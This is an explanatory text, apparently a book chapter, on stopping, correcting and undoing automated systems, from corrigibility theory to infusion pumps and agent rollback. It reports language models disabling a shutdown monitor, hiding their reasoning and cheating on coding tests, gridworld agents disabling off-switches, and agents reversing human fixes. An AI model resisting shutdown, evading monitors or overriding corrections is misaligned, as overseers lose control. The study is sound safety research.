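Hudson's own method, the corrigibility transformation, changes almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts stops and other updates. One example is the agent that earns 10 points for reaching its goal, faces a stop half the time on the direct route, and can give up 2 points to disable the switch. The designers first give it a way to refuse any stop without losing points, so it no longer gains anything by disabling the switch. They then score each route by the points the agent could expect if it refused every stop, even when it accepts them. Finally,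 they add a small bonus for accepting, here 1 point.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Score after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse stops | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept stops | 5 | 11 |
| Disable the switch, refuse stops | 8 | 8 |
| Disable the switch, accept stops | 8 | 9 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts stops. It gets the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not a stop comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. It also receives the whole score when it chooses, before the action begins, and gives no weight to later rewards, so it gains nothing by staying on.

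Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation, with no loss of performance until someone requests an update. The proof about performance assumes that an action has the same consequences whatever goal the agent has. Disabling the update channel must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or it may disable the channel by chance. In practice, the agent also has to predict what would happen if it refused an update. To let it learn this, Hudson suggests applying accepted updates only some of the time during training, much as Orseau and Armstrong's agent ignores some presses of its button.

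In one gridworld test, the agent was supposed to obey stop signals from an official channel and disable an unofficial one. Agents with transformed goals usually did so, while agents trained in other ways almost never did. In a second test, a fruit-picking agent had to accept an update that would make it leave unripe fruit alone. Giving a large reward for updates worked about as well in this test as transforming the agent's goals, although it led some agents to seek out updates.

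Hudson also tried the method on three language models by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor and had the ordinary goal of passing the tests, they disabled it 73 percent of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1 percent. Attempts to hide their reasoning fell from 17 to 0.1 percent.

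The models still cheated about nine times in ten. This is expected, because the method leaves the original goal in place and changes only how the agent responds to correction. The results show only that these models follow a corrigible goal when a prompt describes it, which is weaker evidence than results from models trained on such a goal.

The transformed agent has no reason to repair a broken stop button either, because its score is calculated as if it refused every stop. Designers would have to include repairs in the original goal. They also have to decide which channels are official and who may use them. Hudson warns that whoever controls those channels could change a beneficial goal into one that serves private interests.

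### Is resistance the default?

These designs would matter less if capable agents usually accepted reasonable requests to stop. Thorstad argues that nobody has yet shown that they wouldn't in the most serious cases, when people ask an agent to stop actions that would cause an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad illustrates his objection to Thornley's theorem with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when he asks. Likewise, an agent may prefer to keep running but prefer to shut down once someone has asked it to. One of Thornley's assumptions is that the agent cares only about the consequences of interfering with its shutdown button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects people's wishes would care about interfering after a request. The request is also evidence that continuing could be disastrous.

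Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that designers need this specific training only if the agent is already willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. Defenders of the theorem could reply that agents may misunderstand human preferences or care little about them. Thorstad accepts that this would restore the argument but says the defenders still have to show that it is true.

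Thorstad makes a similar objection to a result by Krakovna and Kramar (2023). They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. For every such function that favors shutdown in a new situation, they can construct others that favor continuing by swapping the rewards of two states. Shutdown is therefore unlikely if there are many states the agent can keep returning to. Thorstad thinks the assumption of equal likelihood is implausible because trained models generalize. For example, someone who has learned not to steal won't take an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. He also considers the existing experiments on shutdown resistance too limited to settle the matter.

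His point about evidence depends on how much the agent learns from the request. Suppose the agent is 99 percent sure the dose helps, and the clinician who errs 30 percent of the time tells it to stop. By Bayes' rule, the agent's confidence falls only to 97.7 percent and the value of continuing falls from 9.7 to 9.3, so the request barely affects its decision.

Thorstad's argument is stronger when the stakes are higher. If the possible harm were 600 instead of 20, continuing would be worth 3.9 before the request and about −4 after it, so the agent would stop. But most people who want to stop a machine aren't warning of a catastrophe. A patient who feels sick and wants less of a drug may never persuade a confident agent that it is wrong, but her stop button still has to work.

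## Stopping, undoing and reversible intervention

The effect of stopping an automated system depends on what it has already done and how much of that someone can undo. If a patient had a long-acting injection in the morning, a stop button that works perfectly can prevent the next injection but cannot remove the drug already in her body, so pressing it may change very little for her.

### Halting, cancelling, restoring and compensating

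Suppose an AI agent is emailing 500 customers about a new price, and an engineer notices after 200 emails that the price is wrong. *Halting* prevents further action, so the agent writes no more emails. *Cancelling* ends an action that has started but not finished, such as sending the ten emails still waiting on the mail server. *Restoring* brings back an earlier state, such as the old price in the database. *Compensating* makes up for effects that nobody can reverse. The company can send a correction to the 190 customers who were sent the wrong price, and honor that price for anyone who ordered.

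A stop, as defined earlier, ends the automation's power to act. It does not undo what the automation has already done, though the person pressing the button may well expect it to. Cancelling an action partway through can also leave a state nobody wanted, such as money that has left one account and not reached the other. In that case the system should either finish the transfer or put the money back.

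### Reversible by when, at what cost and for whom

*POLAR* (2026) cites a definition from research on automated planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. That sequence might take ten years or cost a million dollars. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risk of agents' actions, adds time and cost limits set by contract. It treats a change to something external, such as a financial ledger, as a side effect unless the agent alone can reverse it within those limits.

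Those thresholds protect the parties to the contract, who may not be the people affected. An injection that causes a month of drowsiness might be a nuisance to a retired teacher, but a truck driver might lose his job because of it. A claim that an intervention is reversible should therefore say who can undo it, by when, what expense or harm that would involve, and who would bear it.

### Two drugs and one stop button

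If a drug's half-life *h* is constant, the fraction left after time *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). The table compares a drug with a 6-hour half-life to a depot injection, which releases its drug slowly from the muscle and here has a 3-week half-life.

| Time since the last dose | 6-hour half-life | 3-week half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 50% | 99% |
| 1 day | 6% | 97% |
| 1 week | Practically none | 79% |
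| 12 weeks | None | 6% |

The depot takes 12 weeks to fall as far as the other drug falls in a day. If two patients pressed identical buttons, one could be nearly free of her drug the next morning while the other would hardly notice a difference. Real depots can be worse, because with many of them the drug level keeps rising for days after the injection.

An antidote can cancel a drug's effect without removing the drug. Naloxone blocks opioids within minutes, but it can wear off before the opioid does, and the patient's breathing may then slow again. FDA's examples of closed-loop devices include systems that control body temperature. A system that can both heat and cool can correct its own overshoot by reversing direction, which a drug pump can't do.

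Long-acting injections are useful, especially for people who forget tablets. But each one commits the patient for months, so her main chance to refuse is beforehand. Trying a short-acting form of the same drug first is a good way to learn whether she tolerates it while she can still easily change her mind.

### Counting drug that has not acted yet

Insulin injected under the skin can take an hour or more to reach its full effect. Suppose a patient needs 4 units, and a badly designed controller checks her glucose every half hour without counting earlier doses. It gives 4 units, finds her glucose still high at the next check and gives 4 more, then does the same at the end of the hour. If she presses stop then, the controller gives no more insulin, but she has already received 12 units, 8 more than she needs, and most of their effect is still to come.

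Insulin pumps avoid this by estimating the "insulin on board" and subtracting it:

new dose = dose the reading calls for − drug delivered that has yet to act

At the second check, the controller would then give little or nothing.

Safety limits need the same correction, because a cap on each dose or on the daily total can fail with a slow drug. If a patient gets one equal dose a day, the amount in her body rises until she loses as much each day as she receives. Her body then holds 1/(1 − 2^(−1/*h*)) doses just after each dose, where *h* is the drug's half-life in days. This is 1.07 doses for the 6-hour drug and about 31 for the 3-week drug. Nobody would give a depot daily, but the example shows how much buildup the same daily cap can allow.

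A better limit allows the next dose only if someone could press stop right after it and the patient would stay within a safe range. An agent that buys things needs a similar limit that counts orders it has placed but the store hasn't yet charged for.

### Measuring what an action closes off

Reinforcement learning researchers have tried to give agents a general reason to avoid irreversible actions, without listing every vase an agent might break. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward for the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base the penalty on how many states the agent can still reach, and how quickly:

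*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/*N*) · Σ_*y* max(*R*(*s*′; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0)

Here *s* is the current state, *s*′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all *N* possible states *y*. In a predictable environment, the reachability *R*(*s*; *y*) is γⁿ if the quickest route from *s* to *y* takes *n* steps, and 0 if there is no route. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, and gains don't offset losses.

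The comparison of the two drugs uses one-day steps, a γ of 0.99, and only two states, "treated" and "clear", where "clear" means that no more than about 6 percent of the drug is left. The baseline is giving no dose. Treating a clear patient takes one day. She then takes one day to become clear again after the 6-hour drug, and 84 days after the depot.

| | Reachability of "clear" | Reachability of "treated" | Penalty |
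|---|---|---|---|
| No dose (baseline) | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 6-hour drug | 0.99 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Depot injection | 0.43 | 1 | 0.285 |

The depot's penalty is 57 times as large. But if γ is 1, both penalties are 0, because both drugs wear off eventually. Whether the depot counts as reversible therefore depends on how much the designer chooses to make a day of waiting count. Krakovna and colleagues note that their measure includes the time a route takes but not its other costs, so a painful way back would count the same as a comfortable one of the same length.

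*Attainable utility preservation* is based on goals instead of states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the agent a set of extra reward functions and estimate how well it could pursue each one after an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences, whether gains or losses, divided by the total the agent could achieve after doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues write it as an average. The extra goals can be random, and as few as five were enough in the researchers' small test environments, probably because breaking something makes many goals harder at once.

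Penalizing an agent only for losing the ability to pursue goals doesn't discourage it from avoiding shutdown, because avoiding shutdown makes it better able to pursue almost any goal. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent shut down unless it disabled a switch within two steps. Agents that planned with a penalty on both gains and losses in ability left the switch alone, while those with a losses-only version disabled it, as did those with a relative reachability penalty. However, penalizing gains also discourages useful changes.

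Both measures describe what the *agent* can still do. A sedative that left a patient unable to object for a week might hardly affect the agent's ability to pursue its other goals, and would then score as a minor side effect. A medical version would have to measure the patient's options.

These experiments used tiny grids and, in most cases, perfect simulators. Computing reachability between every pair of states is impractical in much larger environments. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) simplified the idea by rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks achievable, but left environments with randomness to later work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the estimates of attainable reward with other scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight during use, which gives a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This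 is a real advance over guessing the weight, but a low average rate is less useful when one bad outcome can be permanent.

### The baseline problem

A penalty for changing things needs a baseline, and using the agent's starting state, the obvious choice, can make the agent interfere with what people are doing. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and could get there just as quickly without touching the dish. But once the customer ate the sushi, nobody could restore the starting state. When the penalty used either relative reachability or attainable utility measured from that state, the agent took the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually left it there.

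A medical agent with this baseline would have a reason to reverse a nurse's dose change, because the change moves the patient away from the starting state. The penalty is meant to make the agent careful, but it would turn the starting state into a set point and make the nurse's instruction a disturbance to correct.

The *inaction* baseline compares the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. In another test, the agent earned points for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent was penalized at every step that the vase stayed intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. Similarly, a machine that saved a dying patient could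 lower its penalty by then letting him die.

The inaction baseline also may not protect people's corrections of the agent. It protects changes that people were going to make anyway. But a nurse usually overrides a machine because of something it did, so she wouldn't have intervened if it had never acted.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The nurse's new dose is then already part of the baseline, so reversing it would count as a new change. In the sushi and vase tests, agents using this baseline avoided both kinds of bad behavior.

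| Baseline | Compares the current state with | Bad incentive found in tests | Effect on the nurse's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the agent began | Preventing other people's changes | Gives a reason to reverse it |
| Inaction | The state if the agent had never acted | Undoing its own good results | May give a reason to reverse it |
| Stepwise inaction | The state if the agent had skipped its last action | Neither of these | Penalizes reversing it |

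The stepwise comparison has to look ahead, because a depot injection may change little on the first day. The agent therefore predicts what would follow with and without the injection if it took no further action. The comparison also works only if doing nothing is a sensible alternative. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would lead to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car counts as no extra damage.

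Even the best baseline only stops the penalty from giving the agent a reason to undo the nurse's change. If the task still rewards the agent for holding sedation at 10, the agent will raise the dose again whenever that reward outweighs the penalty, so the nurse still has to be able to change the set point.

### Undo in software agents

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) classifies actions by what an agent can do about them afterward. Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools available to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software.

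| Class | What is possible afterward | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | There is nothing to undo | 333 |
| Restorable | The agent can bring back the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | 115 |

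More than half of the tools that change anything fall into the last class. These labels are drafts, partly written by AI. One of the researchers reviewed a sample of 148 labels with AI assistance. He agreed with 75 and put most of the others in a more serious class.

Restoring a state exactly requires a complete record of it, the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and assurance that nobody outside the system has seen or acted on the change. Snapshots provide the record. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that switches an agent's files to another saved version in 0.19 milliseconds, so speed is not the main obstacle. Restoring a snapshot can also destroy evidence, because some older file systems discard everything that happened after the restored point. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that keeps the abandoned changes, so people can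 examine what went wrong and even reverse a mistaken restoration.

The greater danger is that a rollback erases what people did after the agent's mistake. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a whole file always deleted a colleague's later work along with the agent's edit. A merge that compared the versions kept the colleague's work when it was in a separate paragraph. When both had edited the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a test with Git, a system programmers use to track changes, a standard undo command removed a contributor's later change from the project's history and left the agent's change in place. Penalizing an agent for leaving its starting state creates a similar problem, because the penalty also counts people's corrections as damage.

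Rolling back the agent's own memory can cause a similar problem by erasing a person's instructions. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's conversation and environment together to a saved point, so that the agent doesn't act on memories of files that no longer exist. But if a person said "leave the payroll folder alone" after that point, the restored conversation wouldn't contain the instruction unless something carried it forward. A rewind should restore the agent's work but keep every restriction and stop order given since the saved point.

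Undoing one step of a task can leave the rest inconsistent, so some systems undo actions in groups. *POLAR* describes STRATUS, a system that divides an agent's repairs into bounded groups and keeps a stack of completed actions. If a severity measure shows that a group made matters worse, a separate agent reverses that group.

Where no exact inverse exists, developers can use *compensating transactions*. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces them to sagas, a database technique that splits a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with an operation that offsets it. A booking agent might pair "reserve room" with "cancel reservation". SagaLLM, a system for AI agents, relies partly on a language model to devise the compensating steps, but *Robust Agent Compensation* objects that the model may invent details. Writing the inverse beforehand is safer. *CoAgent* (2026) builds every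 tool in three parts, which save the data needed to undo the action, carry it out, and reverse it on request. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves a copy, because no later step could reconstruct the contents.

*Delayed commitment* keeps an action cancellable for longer. *Cordon* (2026) holds external effects such as emails until a check confirms that they fit the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. Because the check uses the user's current intent, a user who says no after the agent has written an email can still stop it from being sent. The delay is acceptable for a newsletter but may not be for a fraud alert.

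*Atomix* (2026) illustrates why booking one trip may require several of these methods. An agent can refund a flight hold and cancel a hotel room for a fee, but it cannot recall the confirmation email, so it should send the email last.

These methods seem less common than they should be. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the part of its design that current systems are furthest from achieving. It also warns that when several agents work on the same data, reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others.

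### How often agents repair their mistakes

Asking the agent to fix its own errors is a poor substitute for such mechanisms. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that AI agents had made in simulated tasks and restarted 12 models from the moment after each error. A full recovery required the model to correct the error, leave protected data intact, finish the task and, if there was a user, tell them about the error.

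The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, recovered fully in 16 percent of its runs without help and in 27 percent with a repair plan. It was tested on only 75 of the errors, and some errors had no known fix. On errors with a proven fix, it recovered fully in 54 percent of runs with a plan.

Telling a model that it had made a mistake barely changed how often it corrected the error. Across all models, agents corrected the error in 28 of 1,437 runs without help, 33 after a notice, 33 when they were also told which action was wrong, and 151 when they were given a repair plan. An operator who tells an agent to "undo that" therefore can't count on it to work out how.

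Finishing the task is also weak evidence that the agent has repaired the original error. In one set of simulated apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the error in place, sometimes including a duplicate payment. When the researchers' software corrected the error before the agent resumed, the agent reversed the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. This is the same kind of override as in the nurse's valve example, though nobody had programmed the agents to hold a set point.

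Dokme and colleagues also looked for the moment when each error became impossible to repair. In the nine cases where they could locate it exactly, the mistaken action itself made repair impossible, so stopping immediately afterward would have been too late. Another 14 errors could still be fixed at the end of the task.

### Messages, data and payments

A company can delete a message from its own server, but a person who has read it may remember it or have passed it on. If an agent emails a patient's diagnosis to her employer, restoring the hospital's database from a backup does not undo the disclosure. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify intentional disclosure to outsiders as irreversible even when the sender can delete the stored message.

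Payments are usually easier to compensate, but a refund can come too late. A refund that arrives after five days restores the customer's balance but doesn't help her pay rent that was due before then. An agent can also make matters worse by retrying a payment whose confirmation went missing. *Agent libOS* (2026) blocks automatic retries after an unknown outcome until there is enough evidence of what happened.

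When an action's effects can't be undone, a person's best chance to intervene is before the action. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see when a rule based on their classes would have required approval. It covered the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a specific action, while a rule that required approval only for changes covered 18. The first rule covered the other 11 because it treated web requests as possible leaks, since an agent can send private data in the address of a page it fetches. In ordinary work, that rule would also have required approval about 1.6 times per run, often enough that people might start approving requests without reading them.

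## Handing control back to a person

Switching a machine off can cause irreversible harm. Patients in shock often depend on an infusion of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026) note in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* that guidelines generally recommend keeping these patients' mean arterial pressure at or above 65 mmHg. Persistently low pressure is associated with more deaths in shock from infection and in shock from a failing heart. If a nurse pressed a button that stopped the infusion, the patient's pressure could collapse within minutes.

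A *safe state* is the condition a system should reach after a stop, chosen so that stopping does not itself cause harm. The same stop button may need to do opposite things on different pumps. The norepinephrine pump should usually keep running at its present rate. An insulin pump should usually stop delivering insulin for a while, because an overdose can become dangerous faster than a gap in treatment.

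The safe state can also depend on what has just happened. A driverless car that stops in its lane may block a fire engine or get hit from behind, so pulling over first is usually better. But in San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It would have been safer for the taxi to stay where it was, but its software misclassified the collision and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet.

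### Stopping at once or under control

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the risks. If the power is cut immediately, a saw that brakes with its own motor will spin for longer, and a crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet will drop its load.

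A norepinephrine pump losing power is roughly like a category 0 stop. Reducing the dose gradually while a clinician watches the pressure is closer to category 1. The comparison is loose because a stopped machine does nothing, but a patient may still need the drug after the pump stops. Still, it suggests giving the nurse one control that stops the automatic adjustments, in case she distrusts the algorithm, and another that stops the drug, in case she finds the wrong one in the syringe.

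### What FDA recommends

FDA's nonbinding 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices deals with safe states mainly through fallback modes, which begin when a device detects a fault. If a fallback mode relies on a person, manufacturers should consider that person's reaction time, training and access to the controls. For example, if a nurse needs three minutes to respond, the fallback mode has to keep the patient safe for longer than that.

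The guidance also covers the start and end of automatic control. *Entrance criteria* are the information about the patient and the device that the system needs before it can start. *Exit criteria*, despite the name, are the information the device gives the user when an automatic mode is ending. A device that started without information about a drug the patient had just received could overdose her. If it stopped without reporting what it had given, the nurse could overdose her.

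The FDA recommends considering limits on the dose, on the total over time and on how fast the dose can change. The total should include drug that the body has not yet responded to. A limit can also be a minimum. For example, a machine that supplies oxygen and anesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21 percent oxygen, about the level in ordinary air. Limits on the rate of change are especially useful for overrides because they give people time to intervene, but they also slow the device down when a patient needs more.

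Devices should also keep a log of settings, mode changes, user inputs and clinicians' interventions, so that investigators can find the cause of a failure. If a manufacturer uses alarms to help control a risk, FDA wants the manufacturer to evaluate them as risk controls.

FDA recommends that nothing impede a user from safely taking over a device in fallback mode. This does not cover a clinician who disagrees with a device that has detected nothing wrong, as the pilots of the 737 MAX did. FDA addresses that case less directly, by recommending that training explain how to leave an automatic mode when the treatment seems inappropriate. The recommendation against impeding a takeover should apply there too.

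Perhaps the most useful recommendation is that manufacturers who instruct users to recognize a dangerous condition and step in should give FDA test results showing that relying on users in this way is adequate.

### A loose sensor cable

In an invented example, a norepinephrine pump is set to hold a patient's mean pressure at 65 mmHg, using the proportional and integral terms described earlier. Each mmHg of error adds 0.2 micrograms per minute directly to the dose and adds 0.01 to a running total every second. The pressure has just dipped to 60 mmHg and the running total is 10, so the pump is delivering 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 11 micrograms per minute when the sensor cable comes loose.

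If the controller treats the missing signal as a pressure of 0, the error jumps to 65. The dose rises to 23 micrograms per minute at once and to 42.5 after half a minute, which could push the patient's real pressure dangerously high. If the dose could increase by no more than 2 micrograms per minute each minute, that rise would take almost 16 minutes.

Felippe and colleagues warn that using the last good reading is acceptable only for very short gaps. Here the last reading was 60, so the controller would keep correcting an error of 5 that may no longer exist. The running total would grow by 3 every minute, and after ten minutes the pump would be delivering 41.

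The controller therefore has to detect the fault and stop calculating. Felippe and colleagues recommend checking whether each reading, and how fast it changes, is plausible. Real blood pressure doesn't fall from 60 to 0 instantly, even when the heart stops. The nurse should still check the patient before checking the cable. In one early system that Felippe and colleagues review, monitoring failures, mostly caused by shivering, interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients.

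In the FDA's example, a sensor is disconnected, and the device alerts the user and can switch to delivering the drug at a predetermined level. In this case, the controller freezes its running total and the pump stays at 11. This is safe only for a while, because the pump no longer responds if the patient gets worse.

To take over, the nurse needs to know why the mode changed, how to fix the problem, how much drug the pump has given and how the patient's vital signs have changed. The message "Sensor error" gives her almost none of this. "Pressure signal lost 40 seconds ago, holding at 11, dose was 6 an hour ago" gives her more, and also shows that the patient's need for the drug has nearly doubled in an hour, which may matter more than the lost signal.

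She measures the pressure with an arm cuff, gets 58, and sets the pump to 14 by hand. Felippe and colleagues estimate that a change in a norepinephrine infusion takes three to five minutes to have an effect, so she should wait before raising the rate again. She also reconnects the cable, and after ten minutes the sensor reads 63.

Reconnecting the cable should restore the reading but not automatic control, because otherwise the pump and the nurse could both correct the same low pressure. FDA recommends that when she chooses to resume automatic control, the device prompt her to enter the treatment she gave in the meantime, so that its safety limits remain accurate. The controller also has to set its running total to a suitable value. The error is now 2, which contributes 0.4 directly.

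| Running total when automatic control resumes | Dose at once (the nurse had set 14) |
|---|---|
| Cleared to 0 | 0.4 |
| Left at its value before the fault, 10 | 10.4 |
| Allowed to grow from the old reading, 40 | 40.4 |
| Matched to the nurse's dose, 13.6 | 14 |

Clearing the stored error would withdraw nearly all of the patient's support, because the running total accounts for almost the whole dose she currently needs. The controller should instead set the running total to the nurse's dose minus the direct contribution, 14 − 0.4 = 13.6, so that the dose doesn't jump. If the nurse has decided that 63 is high enough, she also has to change the set point.

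### Whether the person is ready

The nurse in this example noticed the alarm, understood it and could manage the dose by hand. Automation can weaken all three abilities. Besides the automation bias and complacency described earlier, FDA warns of *loss of situational awareness*, in which a person knows less about the patient or the device because the device makes and carries out the decisions. It also warns of *skill degradation*, in which a person loses the ability to decide and act after automation has done both for long enough.

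Even a careful nurse can lose awareness of a patient's condition, because a control loop can keep the alarms from sounding as the patient gets worse. Suppose a patient begins to bleed slowly at one o'clock, and the monitor's alarm sounds when blood pressure falls below 60.

| Time | Mean pressure | Norepinephrine dose | Low-pressure alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | 65 | 5 | Silent |
| 1:30 | 65 | 10 | Silent |
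| 2:00 | 65 | 20 | Silent |
| 2:30 | 64 | 30, the pump's limit | Silent |
| 2:40 | 55 | 30 | Sounds |

With a fixed dose, the pressure would have fallen early and the alarm would have alerted the nurse. With the loop, the alarm sounds only after the pump can no longer compensate by increasing the dose. The nurse then takes over a patient who has been bleeding for 100 minutes, and she cannot increase the dose either. An alarm that sounded when the dose had doubled would have alerted her 70 minutes earlier. Automation that compensates well for a problem tends to leave the person with a worse situation at handover.

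Researchers have measured takeovers most closely in cars. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator at 70 miles per hour to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, during which a car at that speed covers roughly 60 to 800 meters. They had no reason to hurry, which may explain the slowest times, but a designer who plans for the average driver will leave many people without enough time.

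People can take over from an automated system before they are ready to control it well. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily. Similarly, a clinician can take over a pump in a second by pressing a button, but may need several minutes to work out the right dose.

### Skill after working with AI

Direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centers in Poland. They looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, in the three months before their centers introduced it and the three months after.

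According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterward. The drop was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). This is worrying for anyone who counts on doctors to take over from AI, because these doctors had years of experience with the task.

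However, the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings (Science Media Centre Spain, *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, 2025).

A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after the researchers removed it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

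The seven less experienced doctors' rate improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while the AI was on. Afterward it was 36.3 percent, but almost none of the gain remained once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, so the doctors had learned little from using the AI.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Norway, the odds that an experienced doctor found a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland, the odds ratio for adenomas was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. An odds ratio of around 0.8, a moderate loss of skill, would fit both. The conditions also differed. The Polish doctors worked without AI while their centers were using it routinely, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost it altogether. Doctors who expect to have the AI back soon may search less carefully without it, which would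 be more a change of habit than a loss of skill but no better for the patient.

### How people supervise AI agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time. Their rejection rate was about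 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

An automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic's figures give the following overlap.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

These are large differences, but Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose. They did know somebody was evaluating them, which would normally make people more careful. Because every test used a dangerous command, the tests couldn't measure how often either reviewer would block a harmless one.

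Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users may choose a different mode for risky work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting. In a field study published in February 2026, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

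The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets this as experienced users granting more freedom without intervening much more often. But the rate of interruption nearly doubled, which suggests that many of them had switched from approving every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise slow or reversible work, but it is much riskier when a single command can delete a database, because interrupting a second later is too late. The rates also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

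### When the override is the mistake

People who take over can also make things worse. Felippe and colleagues report that in studies of automated norepinephrine, patients had low blood pressure less than 2 percent of the time under automatic control and 12 to 26 percent of the time under manual control. Sriram and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care nurses who followed detailed instructions took a median of 32 minutes to reach the goals for a patient's circulation. A nurse who switches to manual control out of vague distrust of the machine may therefore harm the patient.

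These figures compare whole periods of automatic and manual treatment, but a nurse usually overrides a pump because something unusual is happening, and the automation may then do worse than its average. In Sriram and colleagues' own experiment, automatic norepinephrine delivery kept pigs' blood pressure within 5 mmHg of the target only 57 percent of the time, on average, during surgery.

Courts and employers provide more direct evidence about overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release defendants before trial. When they did, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10 percent did better.

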